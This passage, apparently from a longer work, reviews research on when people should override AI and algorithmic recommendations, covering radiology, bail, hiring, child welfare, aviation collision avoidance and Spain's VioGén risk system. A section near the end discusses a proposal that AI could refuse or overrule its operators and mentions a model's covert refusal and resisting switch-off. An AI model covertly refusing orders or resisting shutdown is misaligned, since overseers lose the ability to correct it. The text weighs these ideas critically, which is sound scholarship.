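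Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. They also improved the judgments of radiologists who were uncertain and worsened the judgments of those who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors in how radiologists updated their estimates. They describe a radiologist's final estimate with the equation

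log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(the radiologist's own odds).

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds that the condition is present. A radiologist who combined the AI's evidence with their own perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1, and would count only what the AI adds to what they already know. The best-fitting estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. The radiologists' first error was to give the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own.

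Their second error was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the probability at 30%. The AI also estimates 30%, because of the same shadow. The radiologist should stay at 30%, because the AI has added no new evidence. A radiologist who treated the AI's estimate as independent would multiply the odds by almost four and arrive at 62%. One who used the weights from the experiment would arrive at about 40%. Giving the AI too little weight reduces the error from counting the shadow twice, but it also underuses the AI's evidence when that evidence is new.

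These errors matter because the radiologists knew things that could have improved the AI's answers. The researchers measured how well each party ranked patients with a condition above those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' unaided estimates scored 0.88. Letting the radiologists see the AI's answer and then decide did not produce this improvement.

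There are two reasons for caution. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. The participants also had only brief training with the AI and no feedback on their answers. About 48% of them did improve with its help. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses of the data which found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, though people with a realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. The bail study also found that experience did not predict performance. An organisation probably has to measure how its overseers perform rather than choose them by seniority.

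### Hiring managers and child welfare workers

Employers have the same gap in their evidence as bail courts, because they never see how a rejected applicant would have done. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) therefore compared managers instead of individual overrides, at 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who appeared to override the test's recommendations more often made worse hires on average.

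An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring*, which covers 131 locations of these firms, reports that the test made new employees stay about 15% longer. The researchers also used length of stay to judge the quality of a hire. It matters a great deal to firms that constantly have to replace people, but a manager might reasonably prefer someone who works well for a year to someone who works badly for two.

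Overrides did help in one well-documented case, where the algorithm received faulty data. Workers on a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool used public records to give most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros where there should have been a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen.

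The workers often acted as if they knew the correct score. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one shown, and about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations suggest that they were right. Of the calls they investigated in that range, more than half of those whose displayed score was too low led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% of the others.

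The workers were less successful when the tool exaggerated the risk. It labeled the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate one. They investigated 66% of calls with this label and 57% of those that should not have had it, so they overrode the label only a little more often when it was wrong than they did overall. Some of the wrongly labeled families may have needed an investigation anyway.

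De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well because they could still hear the call and look up the original records, where the family's history was correct. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived. The study shows that people with their own access to the facts can catch some failures in an AI's inputs. But it mainly compared the workers' decisions with the tool's own corrected score, so it doesn't show that they improved on the tool when it was working.

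### Testing for private information

Staff can be less accurate than an AI and still know something it doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test for this. It asks whether people's decisions say anything about the outcome once one takes into account everything the algorithm was given. In symbols, the test tries to reject the hypothesis

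*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*,

where *Y* is the outcome, *Ŷ* is the human's decision and *X* is the algorithm's information. The hypothesis says that, among cases with identical information, the human's decision is unrelated to what happens.

To test whether people know something the algorithm doesn't, an evaluator can pair cases that look identical to the algorithm, then swap the two human decisions in some pairs at random. If people know nothing extra, the swapped decisions should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. If the real decisions fit better than nearly all of many random reshuffles, people must have been using information the algorithm didn't have.

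Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors decided whom to admit, and a standard score estimated each patient's risk from nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. The doctors admitted 86% of patients and sent home very few who needed care, but their decisions were right for 55% of patients overall. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% and sent home only slightly more people who needed care.

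The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair changed the number of correct decisions in only 44 pairs, lowering it in 42 and raising it in 2. The doctors evidently knew something the score left out, possibly whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

This result is a reason to look for the missing fact, and perhaps to give it to the algorithm, but it doesn't show that doctors should overrule the score whenever they disagree with it. The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. That may not hold here, because admitted patients can more easily receive the treatment that then counts as proof that they needed admission. The researchers point out that a different specialist usually decided on treatment, which reduces the problem but doesn't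 remove it.

When an AI reads images or long records, no two cases will be identical, so an organisation can instead pair cases that the AI scored the same. This requires no knowledge of how the AI works. The test then shows whether staff add anything to that AI's answers, but it can't show whether they have information the AI lacked or make better use of information it also had.

### Why the measurement has to be repeated

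Like accuracy records, measurements of overrides go out of date when a supplier updates the model. They can also do so when the model's inputs change, for example because a hospital buys new laboratory equipment or records patients' histories differently. In Allegheny County, the scores went wrong without any change to the model. An organisation should run each new version on real cases without acting on its output before letting it decide, and track how often staff's first decisions differ from the AI's. A sudden change in that rate is a sign that something has happened, and it appears long before the outcomes are known.

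The staff's ability to catch errors may change too. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether hotline workers who started after the tool arrived would catch its errors as well as those who had learned to read the records without it. Experienced people may also lose skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI assistance before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the AI and 22.4% afterwards.

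A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. But the study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use the AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

If people's skill declines, an old measurement will overstate the value of their overrides, and the people who rely most on the AI may become least able to correct it. Organizations can continuously check unaided skill by having staff enter a decision before they see the AI's answer. This isn't possible in colonoscopy, where the AI marks the live picture, so a clinic would have to schedule some examinations with the AI switched off.

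### What an override log must contain

Many organisations record only formal overrides, which can miss much of what staff do. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial risk assessment in the United States and observed the work in eight places. In Virginia, a pretrial officer who overrides the recommendation must explain why to the court in writing. Many workers told Riley that they also influenced the result in other ways, such as how they filled in the risk factors, sometimes without leaving a digital trace. The criteria gave them room to do this. One officer objected to the official test of employment and thought what mattered was whether a person's time was structured. Interviews can't show how common this is, but a log that omits changes to the inputs will record some overrides as agreement.

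| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Every case, including those where the two agree | Shows how many of the AI's errors staff missed |
| The inputs the AI received, and who changed them | Reveals informal overrides and faulty data |
| The AI's version, answer and stated confidence | Separates the results of different versions |
| The person's first decision, before seeing the AI's | Distinguishes agreement from deference |
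| The final decision, who made it and why | Allows comparison by person and kind of case |
| How the case came to that person | Shows whether assignment was close to random |
| The outcome and how anyone established it, or a note that nobody can | Prevents missing outcomes from counting as successes |

Staff who override the AI should write down why before they know the outcome, and name the fact that persuaded them. Someone can then check whether the AI had that fact.

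The override rate can be low whether the AI is accurate or not, and whether overrides help or hurt, so managers can't judge the AI by that rate alone. Suppose two hospitals each override 20 of every 1,000 decisions. In the first, the AI makes 20 errors and the staff correct them all. In the second, the AI makes 100 errors and the staff choose their 20 overrides at random, so on average they correct two errors and introduce 18. Overrides raise accuracy from 98% to 100% in the first hospital and lower it from 90% to 88.4% in the second.

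A low override rate can also mean that staff have stopped checking, are put off by the paperwork or are changing the inputs instead. A high rate doesn't show that oversight is working either. The hiring managers who overrode most made worse choices, and the bail judges' override rates had no clear connection with their skill.

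## Choosing a rule for who prevails

If an organisation has no rule for disagreements, whoever is most senior or most stubborn decides. It can avoid this by setting a rule in advance. The rules in use range from always following the AI to always following the person, and a rule that works well for one kind of decision can do serious harm in another.

### The machine prevails

Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft independently of air traffic control. When another aircraft comes too close, the system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to the crew to climb or descend.

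BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, reconstructs the collision near Überlingen in southern Germany that killed all 69 people on a Russian Tupolev and both crew members of a Boeing cargo jet on the night of 1 July 2002. The aircraft were approaching each other at the same height, and the controller noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance systems advised the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Boeing's captain descended, and the Tupolev's crew, who had already started down, kept descending. A copilot with no assigned role on the Tupolev's flight twice drew attention to the advisory to climb, but the captain had no doubt that the controller was right.

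The controller was working alone at two workstations and did not know about the advisories. The Boeing's crew reported theirs after 23 seconds, but he did not notice the message.

The Tupolev crew had no clear rule to follow. Their airline's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres that went against an advisory. The German broadcaster DW reported that Russian officials expected their pilots to consider both the controller's instructions and the system's advisories before deciding for themselves.

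In October 2002 the German investigators recommended requiring pilots to follow advisories whatever the controller said. Training guidance from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, had said since 1997 that pilots should follow the advisory in a conflict. ICAO approved new procedures, to take effect in 2003, that made this an instruction. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the current British version, requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the original clearance. According to ICAO, warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence over the advisory.

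The rule works partly because the system has a narrow task, keeping two aircraft apart for a minute or so. Crews also have only seconds to act, too little time to investigate who is right. And the system has better information than the controller. According to FlightGlobal, a controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Even a pilot who can see another aircraft may be looking at the wrong one, so the FAA, the American regulator, tells pilots in its notice *Responding to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA)* to follow the advisory despite what they see.

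The most important reason is that the two systems issue complementary advisories, so the right move for one crew depends on what the other is about to do. The Tupolev's descent would have been a reasonable way to avoid a Boeing that stayed level, but it was disastrous because the Boeing's crew were following their own advisory to descend. If each crew independently departed from its advisory 5% of the time, at least one would do so in almost 10% of encounters. Letting pilots weigh both instructions would therefore be dangerous even if they had good judgement.

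Engineers can also examine the system's published logic and correct it. IFALPA's *Follow the TCAS RA*, a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, describes problems with reversal advisories, which change a climb to a descent or vice versa when the first advisory is no longer safe. Regulators responded by requiring a new version of the software, and did not restore pilots' discretion to ignore its advisories.

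Little of this applies to an opaque system that learned from data, such as one that flags sepsis. Its task is broader, doctors often have minutes or hours, and no other patient's safety depends on whether they follow its instruction. Nobody can read its logic to find out when it will fail. Its record may still justify letting it prevail, if the organisation has checked its staff's overrides and found most of them wrong. But the record is then the only evidence for trusting the system, and hidden failures can make it misleading. Time pressure is a reason to settle the rule beforehand, but does not by itself justify choosing the machine.

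When the machine always prevails, its failures are also harder to see. A bank whose staff never override its AI has no disagreements to study, whereas aircraft carry flight recorders and their crews report near misses. The bank would need some staff to keep deciding a sample of cases independently. It should also let staff correct what Raz called clear mistakes.

### The human prevails freely

In medicine and the courts, the usual rule is that the AI advises and a professional decides. For example, Spanish police give María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, the output of VioGén, a system that estimates the risk that a man will attack the same woman again. She told the BBC that it is only one element in her decision (*Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*). She sometimes grants a restraining order to a woman with a low score and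 sometimes finds no danger to a woman with a high one.

The rule suits decisions where the professional regularly has information the AI lacks. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, describes a county where the text of an allegation never reaches the state's servers, so developers could not use it to build the county's risk tool. Staff there hear the whole allegation read aloud before anyone looks up the score, so they form their own view of the case before they can defer to the tool. The rule also suits decisions that depend on what somebody values, such as Mary's choice between cancer treatments.

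The downside of letting the human prevail depends on how good the human's overrides are. About 90% of the judges in the bail study did worse than the algorithm they were free to override. Professionals can also make the opposite mistake of accepting whatever the AI recommends, which this rule does not prevent.

One sign of trouble is that similar cases end differently depending on who handles them. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that women seeking restraining orders in Spain face a "postcode lottery", though he says nobody has systematically studied how VioGén influences the courts. Some of the variation could reflect real differences between districts. Where cases reach staff roughly at random, an organisation can rule out such differences and find out whose overrides help.

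### The human prevails with permission

An organisation that distrusts its staff's overrides but does not want to ban them can require someone else to approve them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes a case at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. An alert told Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse, that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because it had not taken the patient's leukaemia into account. By her account, the hospital's rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test was negative.

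The hospital said instead that the protocol was recommended but not required, and that a nurse who strongly disagreed should use clinical judgement and contact the physician. Both accounts may be sincere. Managers can regard a rule as a recommendation while nurses follow it as an order because they believe they need permission to depart from it.

The negative test supports Beebe's judgement but doesn't show that drawing blood was a mistake. Even if the chance of sepsis was only one in ten, a blood test might have been worthwhile, because a missed case can kill and the test carries little risk. Hart had a stronger reason to refuse in Henderson, where the protocol called for a treatment that could have injured the patient.

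Approval helps only if the person who gives it can tell right overrides from wrong ones. In the earlier example, 180 overrides were right and 220 wrong, for a net loss of 40 correct decisions. Suppose each override needs a supervisor's approval, and the supervisor approves 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 144 right overrides and 88 wrong ones go ahead, for a net gain of 56. If the supervisor approves 80% of both kinds, the net loss is 32, which is smaller than 40 only because fewer overrides go ahead.

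A supervisor who sees only override requests will also miss every case in which staff wrongly agreed with the AI. And if asking takes effort, staff may stop asking. In a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, a union that campaigns on the issue, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17% could override the system, 34% needed permission and 31% could not override it at all.

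Staff on Allegheny County's child welfare hotline often override the screening tool, even though they need a supervisor's approval to depart from the default of investigating the highest-scoring calls. The county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the default in 61% of these referrals between December 2016 and November 2018. The department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) reports that supervisors still regularly override the defaults.

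The default nevertheless seems to have influenced decisions. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found that, for the less serious of the county's two types of referral, investigations rose substantially among children whom a newer version of the tool placed in the highest-risk group. Among the children investigated after referrals of this type, the share whose families the county then accepted for services fell by eight percentage points. This could mean the default led staff to investigate families who did not need help. But the county changed other policies at the same time, and the share also fell for the more serious referrals, so the tool may not be responsible.

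Making overrides harder can also preserve a bias in the system. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research finding that the Allegheny tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. It also cites a study in which the workers had been told so little about the tool that they made a game of working out how it behaved. An organisation that requires approval for overrides should therefore compare refused requests with what later happened. If the refused overrides would have been right as often as the approved ones, the approval step is reducing the number of overrides without making them more accurate.

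### One-way override

Spanish police can override VioGén's risk assessment only in the cautious direction. An officer fills in a form about the violence, the aggressor and the victim, and the system rates the risk as low, medium, high or extreme. Under Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an interior ministry order that took effect on 30 June 2025, officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form does not capture, but they may not lower it. The same rule applies at each later reassessment, although the system itself may then assign a lower level.

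Each risk level brings compulsory protection. Police must reassess a woman at extreme risk within 72 hours, one at high risk within seven days and one at medium risk within 30 days. For a woman at low risk, they have 60 or 90 days, depending on whether a court order is in force.

VioGén uses a fixed formula and does not learn from new cases. It is still opaque to its users, because the official in charge declined to disclose the exact formula to the research group AlgorithmWatch, according to the group's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

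This rule has the same effect as acting on a warning from either party. In the lung-clot example, where a missed clot was ten times as harmful as a needless treatment, that was the best policy when between 25% and 91.5% of scans showed a clot. For rarer events, a one-way override makes sense only if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Failing to prevent a murder is much worse than a false alarm, but false alarms use up protection that other women need. The BBC reports that in Málaga the system rates nine or ten women a month as being at extreme risk, and each needs police protection around the clock.

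Officers seldom use their power to change the system's level. A 2014 study, cited by both the BBC and AlgorithmWatch, found that they kept it in 95% of cases. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times story carried by The Star, reports that Spanish officials also put the figure at about 95%. Both figures predate the 2025 rules, so the current rate may be different.

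A woman named Lina reported her former partner to the police in January 2025, and VioGén rated her at medium risk. About three weeks later, before her next assessment was due, she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested her former partner. If VioGén had rated her at high risk, police would have followed up within a week. Nobody can say whether that would have saved her, but an officer's power to raise the risk level could matter in cases like hers.

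The Star also reports a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén. The system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. These cases show that a low score can be fatally wrong, but not how often. Killings are so rare among the more than 831,500 women assessed that even a good system would give many of the victims a low score, because so many women receive one. The ministry's figures for repeat violence are more informative. About 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% at low risk reported further harm.

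To find out whether officers raise the right cases, the ministry could compare women whose level an officer raised with women who had the same original score and kept it. If the officers judge well, a larger share of the first group should suffer further violence. But the extra protection should prevent some of that violence, so the comparison would underestimate the officers' judgment.

A one-way rule gives officers no formal way to correct a level that is too high. But they fill in the form themselves and may repeat the initial assessment until they send the case to court, so an officer who wanted a lower level could get one by changing an answer, as some of the American pretrial workers did. Only a record of changes to the inputs would reveal this.

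### Authority by kind of case or stated confidence

An organisation can also divide the cases between the AI and its staff, as Allegheny County does to some extent. The county's tool sets a default to investigate at the highest scores, and a default not to investigate when the score is between 1 and 12 and every child in the family is at least seven years old. For other referrals, it shows a score but sets no default. The tool therefore has less influence over a family with a toddler than over one with only teenagers and the same low score.

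A system can learn where to draw such lines from past cases, as follows.

1. The organisation collects cases for which it has the AI's answer, an independent answer from its staff, and the outcome.
2. It trains a model to estimate, from the features of a case, the probability that the AI is right (*a*) and the probability that the staff are right (*h*).
3. It chooses a cost *c* for the staff's time, in the same units as accuracy. A value of 0.02 means that handing over a case is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct decision by more than two percentage points.
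4. The AI hands over a new case when *h* − *a* > *c*, and decides it otherwise.
5. The organisation checks the results on cases it did not use for training.

A simpler version omits the estimate for staff and gives them every case where the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, credits C. K. Chow with formalising the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. Later researchers built neural networks that learn during training to reject cases.

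Either version depends on the AI's confidence being calibrated. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of 700 easy cases and 70% of 300 hard ones, and the staff are right on 85% of both. The AI alone would decide 875 cases correctly. If its confidence is calibrated and it hands over every case where that confidence is below 85%, the staff get the 300 hard cases and the total rises to 920. But if the AI reports 90% confidence on the hard cases, it keeps them all and the total stays at 875.

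An organisation can correct this kind of overconfidence by checking the AI's past results and treating a reported 90% as 70%, but it can't correct confidence that is unrelated to how difficult a case is. An AI that gets 875 of 1,000 cases right and reports 87.5% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff choose which cases to take over. If 300 cases went to staff at random, the number of correct decisions would fall to about 868. For a similar reason, sending questions to people based on the model's confidence produced almost no gain in the experiment with GPT-5-mini.

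The staff may be less accurate on the hard cases than they are on average. If they are right on only 65% of those cases, handing the cases to them reduces the total to 860.

An AI that hands over cases when in doubt can withhold correct recommendations, even when its doubts seem reasonable. Alsayed tested several ways for a language model to assess job interview answers and hold back when the evidence was insufficient. On 216 test answers, a method based on scores alone gave 154 recommendations, three of which disagreed with the reference judgement. A method that looked for evidence of each skill gave 200, nine of which disagreed. The fullest version also checked whether the model gave the same recommendation when an answer was reworded. That check made it withhold 11 more recommendations, ten of which had agreed with the reference.

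The interview answers were synthetic and an AI helped produce the reference judgements, so these results are weak evidence about real hiring. The method is still useful for opaque systems, because anyone can reword an input and compare the results without knowing how the system works. Alsayed acknowledges that it cannot rule out confident mistakes. A classifier that had learned to recognise a portable scanner might give the same wrong answer every time and never hand over the case.

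Staff will also not see those mistakes, because this rule prevents many disagreements by having only one party look at each case. The organisation should have staff independently decide a random sample of the cases the AI keeps. If the AI is wrong much more often in that sample than its confidence implies, the threshold is not working.

### The cautious action prevails

Some organisations could let either party insist on the safer action. Under this rule, the AI can stop something the human wants to do, whereas a one-way override gives only the human that power. The rule works well when stopping is safe, cheap and easy to reverse. For example, if a worker suspects or a monitoring system indicates that somebody may be inside a machine's enclosure, the factory can stop the machine and look without first settling which of them is right.

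Letting either the person or the AI order a stop causes more false alarms. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, the person is right 85% of the time, their errors are independent, and 100 of 10,000 cases are dangerous. The AI alone would miss five dangerous cases and stop 495 safe ones. If either can order a stop, they will miss about one dangerous case but stop about 1,906 safe ones. Accepting more than 1,400 extra stoppages to prevent about four misses is reasonable for a machine that restarts in a minute, but probably not for a factory that takes a day to restart.

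The rule is failing if stoppages become so frequent that people work around them. At the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986, operators disabled two automatic shutdown circuits to keep them from interrupting a test.

Many decisions have no safe default. Treating a patient for a lung clot risks serious bleeding, and not treating it risks death. In Henderson, Hart wanted to protect the woman's lungs and the charge nurse wanted to treat a possible infection quickly, so both could claim to be cautious. At Überlingen, climbing was safe only if the other aircraft descended, and flying straight on was unsafe. In bail decisions, detention protects the public but harms the defendant. Even a child welfare investigation, which looks like the careful choice, can frighten a family and take staff away from another child.

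In such cases, "the cautious action" only means the action that avoids the harm the organisation has chosen to treat as worse. It should make that choice openly, by deciding how much worse one error is than the other, and then use the calculation for harms and base rates. Sometimes a third option, such as a quick test, is safer than either proposal, and the disagreement is a good reason to look for one if there is time.

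### An AI that can refuse a human

The most controversial proposal is that an AI should sometimes be able to overrule the person in charge of it. *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Maggetti, 2026) uses two thought experiments to argue that an AI which always trusts human instructions is dangerous when the humans are careless or malicious.

The first is based on Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received a satellite warning of five American missiles in September 1983. Petrov judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more missiles and because radar had not confirmed the warning. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Maggetti imagines a fully autonomous AI in his place that relies on its sensors and begins a nuclear response.

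In the other case, Chernobyl has an AI that can only give advice. It detects that the reactor is unstable and recommends a shutdown, but the supervising engineer has the alarm silenced. The AI keeps recording the danger accurately until the reactor explodes.

Maggetti concludes that authority should go to whichever party guards against the worse error. In nuclear warning systems, a false alarm is worse than a failure to act, so humans should have a veto and a guaranteed minimum time to think. In reactors, chemical plants and flight control, failing to act is worse, so the AI should be able to shut things down against orders. He suggests that only a regulator should authorise changes to the AI's limits, and that disabling the AI should require at least two officials and immediate notice to the regulator.

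History supports part of this. The Chernobyl operators did disable protections meant to stop them, and a protection is weak if the person it restrains can switch it off. Modern airliners already have flight-envelope protection, which overrides a pilot's commands if they would exceed the aircraft's aerodynamic or structural limits.

But these examples justify machines with fixed limits that a regulator can test, not an opaque AI that judges which humans are untrustworthy. An engineer can check that a shutdown triggers at a given pressure, but there is no equivalent check that a neural network will refuse only dangerous orders. An organisation that gave an AI this power would still have to decide whether to trust the AI or the human, and would be less able to correct a mistake. Maggetti himself regards the loss of control and the opacity of advanced systems as serious objections, and says that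 his proposals have not been shown to be feasible.

The thought experiments are also weak evidence. To test their plausibility, Maggetti asked three chatbots what an AI would have done, and their answers largely matched his scenarios. That shows little about how a real system would behave. Engineers could have built Petrov's two main reasons, the small number of missiles and the lack of radar confirmation, into an automatic system. The principle of guarding against the worse error also doesn't help when both errors are catastrophic. Maggetti accepts that in practice regulators have to guard against both.

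What the AI is refusing makes a large difference. If it openly declines an order and leaves the equipment in a safe state, people can still do the job another way. But if it resists being switched off, they lose their protection against errors in its goals. An organisation can reasonably allow the first in limited circumstances without allowing the second. The refusal has to be open, because when it is covert, like GPT-6 Astra's, people cannot tell a principled objection from a fault.

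### Matching the rule to the decision

An organisation can use more than one rule. In Spain, police can raise VioGén's risk level but not lower it, while a judge in the same case can depart from it in either direction. A hospital might let its AI prevail on routine scans, let doctors freely override it for patients with a condition it handles badly, and send the most serious disputes to a third party.

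An organisation can't know which rule will produce the best decisions until it has measured how often its staff are right to override the AI, so it should treat its first choice as provisional. If most overrides prove right, it can give staff more freedom. If most prove wrong, it can require approval for overrides or limit them to particular kinds of case. Each row of the table describes the conditions that favour a rule.

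| Rule | Reversibility | Time available | Checkability | Measured override quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine prevails | Mistakes are reversible, or people can inspect and test the system's logic | Seconds, or too many cases for staff to review | Staff cannot check the answer in time | Most overrides are wrong |
| The human prevails freely | Mistakes are reversible, or the choice depends on the values of the person affected | Enough to examine the case | Staff can check the answer or have facts the AI lacks | Most overrides are right |
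| The human prevails with permission | Waiting for approval does no lasting harm | Enough to reach an approver | The approver can check the reason for the override | Mixed, but approvers can tell good overrides from bad |
| One-way override | One kind of mistake is irreversible and much worse than the other | Enough for a second look | Staff can see signs of danger that the AI was not given | Cautious overrides prevent enough harm to justify their cost |
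| Authority by kind of case or confidence | Mistakes in the cases the AI keeps are reversible, or rare enough to accept | Enough to pass a case to staff | Past outcomes show where each party does better | Good for some identifiable kinds of case and poor for others |
| The cautious action prevails | Stopping is reversible and going ahead may not be | Enough to stop, but not to settle who is right | People can investigate after stopping | Less important, if needless stops are cheap |
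| The AI can refuse a human | Refusal leaves a safe state that people can change later | Too little to consult a second person | A regulator can test the limits that trigger a refusal | People have a record of overriding essential safety limits |

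## Sending disagreements to a third judge

An organisation that doesn't want either the human or the AI to win by default can send the disagreement to a third judge, who may be a colleague, a panel or another AI. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a simple version for medicine called the rule of disagreement. A doctor makes a diagnosis, and then an AI makes its own. The doctor goes ahead if the two match, but a second doctor has to give an opinion if they don't.

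Kempt and Nagel base their argument on the fact that a doctor can't exchange reasons with an opaque AI as she would with a colleague. She must either adopt a diagnosis she can't confirm or reject it without being able to say what is wrong with it. They compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with a diagnosis and dies before explaining why. They think the doctor should not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

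The comparison is less decisive than they suggest. The colleague's record would still be a good reason to doubt the first diagnosis, and if it was much better than the doctor's, the patient might be better off with the colleague's answer. But the rule only requires the doctor to ask somebody else to take a look, and few people would object to that.

The rule works only if the doctor reaches a diagnosis first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel warn that doctors may look at the AI's answer and then work backwards to a matching diagnosis. They suggest a system that responds only after the doctor has entered a diagnosis. As an exception, they would let laypeople use a suitable AI on its own where there are no doctors, because the need for care outweighs the risk of misdiagnosis.

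Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. A doctor and an AI may reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and the doctor can't tell which. Jongsma and Sand conclude that a second doctor would have to review the agreed cases too, so the AI would add work instead of saving it.

Agreement between the radiologist and the AI doesn't prove that their answer is right, but it can be strong evidence. In the lung-clot example, between 0.9% and 3.5% of the agreed answers were wrong, depending on how many errors the two shared. When they disagreed, the AI was wrong 14% to 23% of the time. A second radiologist will therefore find far more errors per hour by reviewing disputed scans than agreed ones. Checking a random sample of the agreed scans is enough to show whether shared errors are more common than the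 hospital thinks.

Pozzi and colleagues use an imaginary case to raise practical problems with asking a second doctor to settle a disagreement. A 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung also has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr Parker wants to monitor the patient without treatment. Finding a second doctor may take too long, and that doctor may recommend a third option.

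Delay is a good reason not to use the rule in an emergency. A third proposal is less of a problem, and may even be the best of the three. Pozzi and colleagues themselves suggest that Dr Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither side had proposed. But the hospital needs to establish in advance who makes the final decision if all three judges differ.

### When the third judge makes the same mistakes

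The rule's main weakness is that the second doctor may have the same limits as the first, since both have had similar training and are looking at the same scan. If a clot is too faint for one radiologist to notice, another may well miss it too, and the two of them will then outvote the AI even though it is correct.

Berger and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of this arrangement when all errors are independent and the two people are equally good. With pH for the accuracy of each person and pA for that of the AI, it is

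accuracy = pH·pA + pH(1 − pA)·pH + (1 − pH)pA·pH.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI agree on the right answer. The second term covers cases where the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person sides with the first person. The third covers cases where the AI is right, the first person is wrong, and the second person sides with the AI.

For radiologists who are right 85% of the time and an AI that is right 95% of the time, the three terms are 80.75%, 3.6% and 12.1%, which add up to about 96.5%, better than the AI alone. But if the second radiologist always gave the same answer as the first, the first radiologist would win every disagreement and accuracy would be 85%. If the second radiologist repeats the first one's answer in more than about 13% of cases and judges independently in the rest, the hospital would do better to follow the AI every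 time.

Berger and colleagues tested the arrangement on the ten datasets mentioned earlier, which contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They simulated the tie-breaking by taking judgements people had made without the AI and trying every possible pair of people on each case, so the second person didn't know there was a dispute or what either side had answered.

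In all ten datasets, using a second person to break ties was more accurate than giving one person advice. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

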